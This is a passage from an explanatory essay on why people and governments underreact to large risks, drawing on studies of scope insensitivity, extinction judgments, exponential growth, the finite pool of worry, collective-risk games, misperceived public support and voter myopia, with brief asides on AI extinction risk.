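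People also give more to one person they can picture than to people who appear only as a statistic, which is called the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct this by teaching people about the effect. People then gave less to the identifiable victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell.

The effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 study and found no support for it. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, and the confidence interval ruled out anything above 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. FORRT's *The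 "identified victim" effect* reports that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. These results also cast doubt on the lesson about teaching, since there may have been no bias to correct.

Identifying a victim seems to affect people's feelings more reliably than their donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, adding a child's picture or story intensified people's emotions each time the researchers measured them. It never made people willing to donate more, and in one experiment they were willing to donate less. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference in effectiveness between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Advice to illustrate a large danger with a single victim therefore rests on weak evidence if the aim is to get people to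 pay.

The evidence for scope insensitivity does not depend on these studies, but people can use large numbers when they have another number to compare them with. The bird study gave each person only one number. Barnfield's participants saw two policies side by side, and the number of lives saved influenced them more than the timing or the cost.

### How bad extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

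Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people about catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of humanity. In a first survey, 78% of the Americans surveyed thought extinction would be bad. In the main experiments, most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% dying as worse and 100% dying as worst. The table shows how many of these participants thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

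| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% (could be chance) |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the claim about immediate deaths, since they make the immediate suffering less prominent, and the reminder supports the claim about the long term.

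Parfit's answer depends on more than the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills everyone, 1.6 billion more, so anyone who counts only deaths is right to think that the first step is larger. People who disagree with Parfit may have thought about future generations and decided that lives which never begin are not a loss. Some participants may also have guessed from the reminder what the researchers wanted to hear. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not think extinction uniquely bad.

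*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 2,147 participants, of how people rank the prevention of extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, so most did not treat the risk as zero. Among Americans, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

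When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The median probability at which participants said extinction would deserve top priority was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

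These answers are hard to reconcile if the standard is expected loss. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or 4 million for each year of the century. But expected loss is not the only reasonable standard, and people may believe that they owe more to those who are suffering now. Coleman and colleagues also did not closely examine how much people thought a given effort would achieve.

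Two experiments tested whether better reasoning would change the ranking:

- **A smaller disaster for comparison.** Some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. They then set a lower bar for extinction, with a median of 9.5% instead of 20%. But they were no more inclined to put extinction ahead of issues such as health care and education.
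- **Lessons in expected value.** Others spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities did not change either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell, from 12% to 5%, so the lessons if anything weakened the case for acting.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and not based on their estimates. A difference between their two untreated groups counts against the idea that priorities are fixed. Both experiments measured priority on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. The untreated groups, which were separate samples questioned within months of each other, averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. This suggests that the questions people answer beforehand can affect their priorities,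 even though the two lessons in reasoning did not.

### Growth

Weighing a future harm also requires estimating how large it will be when it arrives, and people do this badly when the harm grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an infection has 100 cases and doubles every three days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, and there are 102,400 cases. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days, and assumes another 100 will be added every three days, expects only 1,100.

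In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved the answers.

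This error can reverse a decision about a distant harm. Suppose a harm does one unit of damage a year now and doubles every decade, so that in 50 years it does 32 units a year. At a discount rate of 5%, those 32 units are worth about 2.8 today, which is more than the present damage. Someone who expects the harm to grow by one unit each decade predicts 6 units, worth about 0.5 today, and will think the problem can wait, even with the same discount rate and the same facts about the present.

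In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans saw the spread of COVID-19 as roughly linear, conservatives more than liberals. Telling people about the bias improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing. This result is more encouraging than Wagenaar and Sagaria's, perhaps because people were judging something they were watching every day. Ritwik Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a stronger bias also reported following fewer safety measures, although this is a correlation based on self-reports.

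Officials can make growth easier to understand by changing how they present it. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that most people greatly underestimated how many infections a measure would prevent, but did somewhat better when they read how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate. When they were asked how much time the measure would gain, the median answer was correct. People who cannot picture a hundred thousand cases can apparently still understand that a measure gives hospitals another month to prepare. Forecasts of AI progress are hard to grasp for the same reason, because many measures of AI capability have also doubled repeatedly.

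## Whether one worry crowds out another

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so concern about one problem displaces concern about another. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who wrote about it in 1991, and Weber later applied it to climate change. If the hypothesis is true, frightening people about one catastrophe will make them worry less about other dangers that may deserve as much concern.

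### Farmers in the Pampas

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Hansen, Marx and Weber ran with farmers in the Argentine Pampas. As Weber describes it, the farmers planned a growing season in two scenarios with the same decisions, but the second included a seasonal forecast of bad weather. In each scenario, they rated from 0 to 10 their worry about politics (including its effect on taxes), the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. With the forecast, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

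The correlations are weak evidence of a limit on worry because they compare different farmers. A farmer with irrigated fields and a large tax bill has good reason to worry about politics but not about rain. The drop in worry about politics is stronger evidence, but a farmer who expects a poor harvest also expects less income to tax, so politics may really have mattered less in the second scenario.

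Weber's other example is that Americans seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties as they became more concerned about terrorism after September 11, 2001. The idea soon reached policymakers. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, cites the example of the Argentine farmers in a passage on cognitive limits on people's ability to adapt.

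### Doing one thing and stopping

Weber also noticed that worried people often take one precaution and then no more, a pattern she named the single-action bias. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming tended to change how they grew their crops, protect their prices on the futures market, or lobby the government. They hardly ever did more than one, though a combination might have protected them better. Radiologists do something similar when they stop looking after finding one abnormality on an X-ray and miss others.

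Weber's explanation is that worry prompts people to act and fades once they have done something about the danger, whether or not it was the most useful thing to do. In the Pampas, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to insure their crops (−0.47).

But storage, irrigation and insurance all cost money, and having one may make the others less valuable, so a farmer who pays for only one may be choosing sensibly. That explanation doesn't apply to radiologists who stop looking after they find one lesion, since finding it does nothing about the others. They may stop, though, because they think they have explained the patient's symptoms, not because they feel less worried. A better test would measure worry before and after the first precaution and check whether it fell by more than the danger did.

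### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The finite pool of worry is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that attention is limited, so people read and talk less about one problem when another fills the news. The other is that political agendas are limited, so a government busy with one problem neglects the rest. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone can stop reading about climate change and still worry about it just as much, and a government can shelve a bill that most voters want.

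Priority is a ranking, so one issue can rise only if another falls. *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization*, a study of Finnish opinion, notes that the priority people in Finland and across Europe gave to the environment and climate fell notably between 2019 and 2023, while inflation and energy became more important to them. They may have worried about the climate as much as before. Likewise, a low rank for AI among voters' issues would not show that voters are unconcerned about it.

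The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the claims about worry and attention, because a frightening new threat reached most of the world within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change was fell significantly on only one of four questions, the one about "you and your family", by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). Respondents had become very slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

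But people tweeted much less about the climate. Tweets containing the word "climate" made up 0.145% of UK tweets with a location attached in the year before the pandemic, and 0.064% between March and August 2020. This share would also fall if people tweeted more about other things, but the total number of tweets would have had to more than double to explain the whole drop.

Evensen and colleagues asked how real and how serious climate change was, which is closer to belief than to worry, so people could have given the same answers while feeling less anxious. Climate protests and Australian wildfires were in the news between the two surveys and might have raised concern enough to hide any effect of the pandemic. But respondents who had heard about these events did not change their views more than those who had not.

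For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China about their worries. A 2020 poster about the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, lists 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about the climate. Some saw the two problems as related, but this did not fully explain the link, so anxiety about one threat may spread to others.

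The economy and unemployment gained attention along with COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was causing the economic trouble. So a new crisis does not take attention away from every other problem.

Some evidence suggests that one worry does crowd out another. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), Smirnov and Hsieh report that climate tweets contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. They took this as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis. But if the most anxious people had switched to tweeting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would have been calmer even if nobody worried less about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for the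 hypothesis mixed.

If people pay less attention to a risk, they might also worry about it less eventually. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, could make it seem more frightening and more worth addressing (described in CU Boulder, 2020). Evensen and colleagues' second survey came only three months into lockdown, and Sisco and colleagues' data end in August 2020, so both studies may have ended too early to detect a decline in worry.

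*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) followed individual users of the social network Bluesky, using 645.5 million reposts from before and after the start of the Iran war on February 28, 2026. Users who reposted more about Iran also tended to repost more about Israel and the Palestinians, while other topics, both political and non-political, lost share. Among users whose reposts about the three conflicts studied had mostly concerned Ukraine, nearly half now focused mostly on Iran. The number focused on Ukraine partly recovered over the following three months.

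Some of this switching may not involve any loss of attention to Ukraine, because Kalashi and colleagues classified users by the proportion of their reposts on each topic. Someone who reposted ten posts about Ukraine in each period, and 20 about Iran in the second, would count as having switched to Iran.

### What governments put aside

Governments are less able than individuals to take on a new problem without dropping an old one. Ministries and committees can work on many issues at once, but a major reform also needs time from the whole parliament and the government's leaders, and a crisis uses up that time.

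Knill and Steinebach (2022), in *What has happened and what has not happened*, studied how the pandemic changed the policy agenda in Germany. Protecting the economy took up much more of the agenda, while immigration, climate and the environment received less attention. Policy areas did better if their advocates could present them as relevant to the crisis. They also looked at four earlier economic crises and found that policy areas that had lost ground rarely regained it unless their advocates could link them to a new crisis. Reforms that a crisis delays may therefore never happen.

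Shares of an agenda always add up to 100%, so some areas had to lose when others gained. Those areas' failure to recover is more informative, although the evidence comes from one country and a few crises. Less attention is not always bad for a reform. Knill and Steinebach accept that politicians may compromise more easily over an issue once it matters less to their strategy.

The claims about attention and political agendas hold up in these tests, though neither holds for every issue. The claim about worry has little support. A campaign about one danger is therefore unlikely to reduce the public's concern for others, but it may take news coverage and parliamentary time away from them.

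### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

People who work on AI have also argued about crowding out. Critics say warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in the critics' reasoning. For example, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment.

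In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

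Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. These changes would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

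| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | p-value, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

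Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it narrowly misses significance. The June experiment did not replicate it, and is better evidence because it had more participants and each rated every statement about a type of outcome instead of one chosen at random. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so a difference between the countries may explain the different results. June participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

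These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people take present harms less seriously. They are weaker evidence about attention, because the questions reminded participants of those harms. Outside an experiment, someone absorbed by a story about extinction might not think of biased hiring software.

Five headlines also cannot reproduce months of news coverage. Much of the competition between worries happens before anyone reads the news, because editors have limited space, legislators limited time and funders limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against one worry distracting individuals from another, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

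Over months, warnings about extinction could even help with present harms by drawing attention to AI in general, just as interest in Iran went along with interest in Israel and the Palestinians on Bluesky. Or they might take up the limited time a parliament has for AI. To find out, researchers would have to track news coverage, bills and budgets for both kinds of risk over several years.

### Why interest fades before a problem is solved

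Public interest can also fade without a new crisis to displace it. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" through which many domestic problems in the United States pass:

1. Some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested.
2. The public becomes alarmed, often after dramatic events, and is confident that the problem can soon be solved.
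3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people enjoy driving them.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others are bored. By then, another issue is usually reaching the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. However, the agencies and programmes that governments created while interest was high almost always persist.

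Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority badly, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or had stopped being exciting. Climate change meets the second condition well, because many people benefit from burning fuel. Catastrophic risk from AI also meets it, since companies and their customers benefit from the systems that create the risk.

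Downs based the cycle on observation and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the cycle with 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as new agencies, mergers and closures. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental organisations, for instance, came between 1970 and mid-1982. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

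In five policy areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. General growth in the federal government may explain part of this increase. But the result supports Downs's view that a short period of intense concern can have lasting effects if governments create an organisation before interest fades. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in the 1960s to fight poverty, was still running in 1972, though with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

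## Why groups and governments wait

People may lose interest in a problem, as Downs described, but a group can also fail to act when every member is worried and well informed. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country does best if the others do the cutting. Governments also have reason to wait because voters give them little credit for preventing disasters.

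### The collective-risk dilemma

A laboratory game called the collective-risk dilemma reproduces this problem with real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not given, and the researchers spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on their group. They knew the chance from the start.

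Each player's fair share of the target is €20. The table shows how much a player can expect to keep on average and how many groups succeeded.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | All six give €20 | Nobody gives anything | One player gives €20 but the group fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 | 0 of 10 |

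The groups facing a 10% risk were right to miss the target, at least if they cared only about the money. Reaching it would have cost each member €20 to prevent an expected loss of €4. At a 50% risk, the expected loss was also €20, so members had nothing to gain on average from reaching the target.

The 90% groups are harder to explain, because reaching the target left each player with five times as much as giving nothing, yet half of these groups failed. Whether a player gains by giving depends on the other five. If they give €100 between them, the sixth player keeps €20 by adding the last €20 and can expect only €4 by adding nothing. If they give far too little, the sixth player's €20 is wasted. If they give €120, the sixth player can give nothing and keep all €40. Everyone giving a fair share and nobody giving are therefore both stable outcomes, and no single player can move the group from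 the second to the first.

But mistrust alone does not explain the failures. Suppose a player thinks the others will give either exactly €100 or far too little. Giving €20 is the better bet if the chance of the €100 is above one in nine, so a little trust is enough to make giving worthwhile. The groups that failed at the 90% risk level also missed the target only narrowly. This suggests most players were willing to pay, but some hoped somebody else would cover the last few euros.

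The original experiment had only ten groups for each level of risk, but later experiments have used the same design. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the 90% version, followed by games in which players started with between €20 and €60. Poorer players contributed more than their share.

Groups do better when players can communicate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three "poor" players give the maximum for three rounds and three "rich" players give nothing. When the players could then choose, the rich still gave much less. But groups were far more likely to succeed if players could announce how much they intended to give, because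 the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results with communication. Committed free riders did not change their behaviour, but the more generous players kept contributing for longer when their group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew they needed exactly €120, but countries do not know how much carbon dioxide would make the polar ice sheets collapse. One widely cited estimate puts the threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million.

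*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05, whoever had paid for it. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15, which the researchers called a catastrophe. Before contributing, the students each proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

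When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe. In both groups that failed, one person had given far less than they pledged. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all ten groups failed, and so did all ten in a version where both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Four of these 20 groups had given enough to have some chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but that chance was never more than 20%.

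A player's incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and each of the other nine players gives 15 chips. Someone who gives 14 instead of 15 saves €1 but forgoes €0.05 and triggers a loss of €15, so giving less makes no sense. If the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, giving less would still trigger a loss of at least €10, so the decision is the same.

If the threshold is between 100 and 200, each chip above the first 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 (1% of €15) to the player who buys it, and with the usual €0.05 the player gains €0.20. The chip costs €1, so the player is better off keeping the money. But all ten players gain €0.20 from the chip, or €2 in total, so the group loses when its members hold back.

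An extra chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower. If the range is R chips wide, the chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros, which is more than its €1 price only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges all centred on 150 chips.

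| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The success rate fell to zero between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The first and last rows match the results in the 2012 paper exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not separate confirmation.

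Groups also fell far short of their pledges when the threshold was most uncertain. With a fixed threshold, they proposed 152 chips on average, pledged 147 and gave 151. With the widest range of possible thresholds, they proposed 166, pledged 158 and gave 77. Players' questionnaire answers suggest that they made high proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where countries agree on an ambitious goal and then pledge too little to reach it.

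A threshold still has some effect when people don't know exactly where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg's (2014) *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* reports that groups gave 49 chips when there was no threshold and 77 when it was uncertain. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues, by contrast, that talk of climate tipping points does not trigger action because the tipping points are so uncertain and seem so abstract. Both papers may be right, since the students in the experiment knew the range of the threshold and the size of the loss, while the public knows neither.

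Other experiments suggest that uncertainty about the threshold does not always make cooperation collapse. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, with $40 each and a 90% loss if the group failed. When the threshold was $120, groups gave $119 on average. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they gave $101. The best amount for the group in that case was about $107, because guaranteeing safety would have taken all the players' money. These groups gave close to the best amount and would still have faced more than a 50% chance of disaster.

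Groups are also less likely to act when safety costs more. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, ran a larger online experiment with 750 people in groups of five. When the threshold was half their money, every group reached it if they knew where it was, and 80% gave that much if they did not. When the threshold was three-quarters of their money, those figures fell to 64% and 28%. At this higher threshold, more than a third of groups failed to avoid a costly catastrophe even though they knew how much they had to give.

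Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a threshold approaches, by detecting early signs that the climate is becoming unstable. Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups such a warning halfway through the earlier game. Of the groups that learned the threshold to within 10%, 70% gave at least $120, compared with 30% of the groups without a warning, though with ten groups in each condition this could be chance. A warning accurate to within 30% made little difference, with 40% of groups giving that much. In the larger experiment, the warning also told groups that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They gave more, but were no more likely to reach the threshold than groups that had faced a high, uncertain one from the start.

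Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if the threat of environmental disaster is too uncertain to deter countries, they should punish one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that do not join. A country that would lose more from those restrictions than it gains from staying out will want to join if it expects others to. Competing AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI.

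### Misjudging what other people will do

In all these games, players have to guess what the others will do, and outside the laboratory people often guess wrong. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would do so, according to Our World in Data, and the guess was too low in every country.

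Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people wrongly believe that most others do not share their view. In Evans's (2024) *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, an interview for the news site Carbon Brief, the researchers say that most people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more to a common good when they expect others to contribute. In 110 of the 125 countries, most people thought that supporters were a minority, so conditional cooperators may be holding back because they underestimate support. The researchers suspect that this underestimate arises because the media have given too much attention to a few sceptics, and because people mistake slow progress for a lack of commitment.

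Politicians may also underestimate public support for climate action. Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* reports that delegates to the UN Environment Assembly underestimated it about as much as the public does, even though the delegates know more about the climate. A minister who thinks most voters would refuse to pay for climate action has a reason to put it off.

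But telling a survey researcher that you would give 1% of your income doesn't commit you to giving it. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. They guessed that 34% of the others would say they were willing, which was nearly right, and that 23% would give, which was almost six times the actual share.

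Tiede warns against comparing the 37% and the 4% too directly, because more people might have given with more time or a choice of charity. But the result reverses the usual account, since conditional cooperators who learned the truth about other people's donations, rather than their opinions, would have a reason to give less.

Tiede and colleagues suggest that both errors arise because people who are unsure of a percentage shift their guess towards the middle, and so underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. Tiede says in the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* that this could account for part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance. It probably cannot account for all of it, because someone who shifts a true figure of 69% towards 50% might guess 60% or 55%, but not 43%. People seem to be more pessimistic about others than uncertainty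 alone would make them.

### Telling people the truth about each other

Many researchers hoped that correcting these errors would be an easy way to get people to act, and some early results were promising. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, cite an experiment in which Americans who learned that most Americans were angry about climate inaction became more supportive of climate policy. But they note that many such experiments used invented figures, which may have made other people's support look stronger than it is.

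Geiger and colleagues used real figures in a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others accept that humans are changing the climate. The average gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Showing people the true figure had almost no effect. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the estimated effect was 0.05 and could be due to chance.

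A German study of 2,801 people, described in University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little*, makes it less likely that the explanation is people disbelieving the figures or quickly forgetting them. Those who had underestimated public support corrected their view, and still held the corrected view two weeks later. But their own beliefs, policy preferences and plans to change their behaviour stayed the same. They also thought climate policies were slightly more feasible at first, but this effect had faded by the second survey.

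Results also vary with the message, and possibly with the country. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* compares three messages in 42 countries. A message that a growing number of people are worried about the climate and acting on it raised support for climate policies by 1.3 points out of 100 and the share of people willing to post about the climate by 7 percentage points, but it did not get people to plant more trees. Telling people how many others call climate change an emergency raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points in countries with relaxed social norms, such as the Netherlands, and not at all in stricter ones, such as Singapore. The difference between countries was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

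In Tiede's experiments, people who read that 68% of others were willing to give said they were more willing to give themselves. People who read that only 4% had given did not say they were more willing than a comparison group. Neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold back mainly because they misjudge others.

The games suggest why the messages do so little. A player in Milinski's game who learns that the others will pay can save the group's money, including their own, by adding the last €20, but a household that learns that most of its neighbours support climate policy is no closer to making a difference with its own 1%. Opinions are also weaker evidence than pledges of what others will do, and most of Barrett and Dannenberg's players broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. Correct figures on public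 support might be more useful to politicians, since a government that believes it has a majority can pass a law that binds everyone.

### What voters reward

Even a government that could act alone may gain few votes by preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared natural disasters, government spending and election results in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

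A government that spends $10 million on strengthening buildings and raising levees will prevent about $150 million of damage but win no votes. If it waits and spends the money on relief instead, it will win votes and help some of the victims, but the damage will still happen. Healy and Malhotra conclude that officials therefore spend too little on preparedness.

The $15 is an average, so the next dollar may not achieve as much. A town that has already raised its levees will gain less by raising them again. But preparedness would still pay for itself unless the estimate were about 15 times too high.

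Short terms of office make the problem worse. If a flood has a 1% chance of striking each year, the chance that it strikes during a four-year term is about 4%, so an official who pays for flood defences will probably leave office before anyone sees them work. Voters also tend to give less weight to benefits that arrive late, but even patient voters cannot easily reward an official for protection against a flood that has not happened.

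This may mean that voters are short-sighted, as the title of Healy and Malhotra's paper implies, or that they judge officials by the little they can observe. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied county-level results in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, which no politician controls, but they responded far more strongly to what the officials did about it. When a president turned down a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, so these voters were paying attention and could tell the two officials' roles apart.

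*Learning about voter rationality*, a theoretical paper, argues that even a rational voter's choice can depend on events outside politicians' control, because those events change what the voter learns about the politicians. A flood shows voters how well a governor copes in an emergency. They learn much less from a levee that has never been through a flood, since they cannot tell whether it is strong or they have been lucky. If this explains why relief wins votes and preparedness does not, teaching voters to think further ahead will not help much, but independent inspections that show how well prepared a place is might. Officials have the same incentive to wait whether voters are shortsighted or are learning in this way.

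### Reform after a disaster

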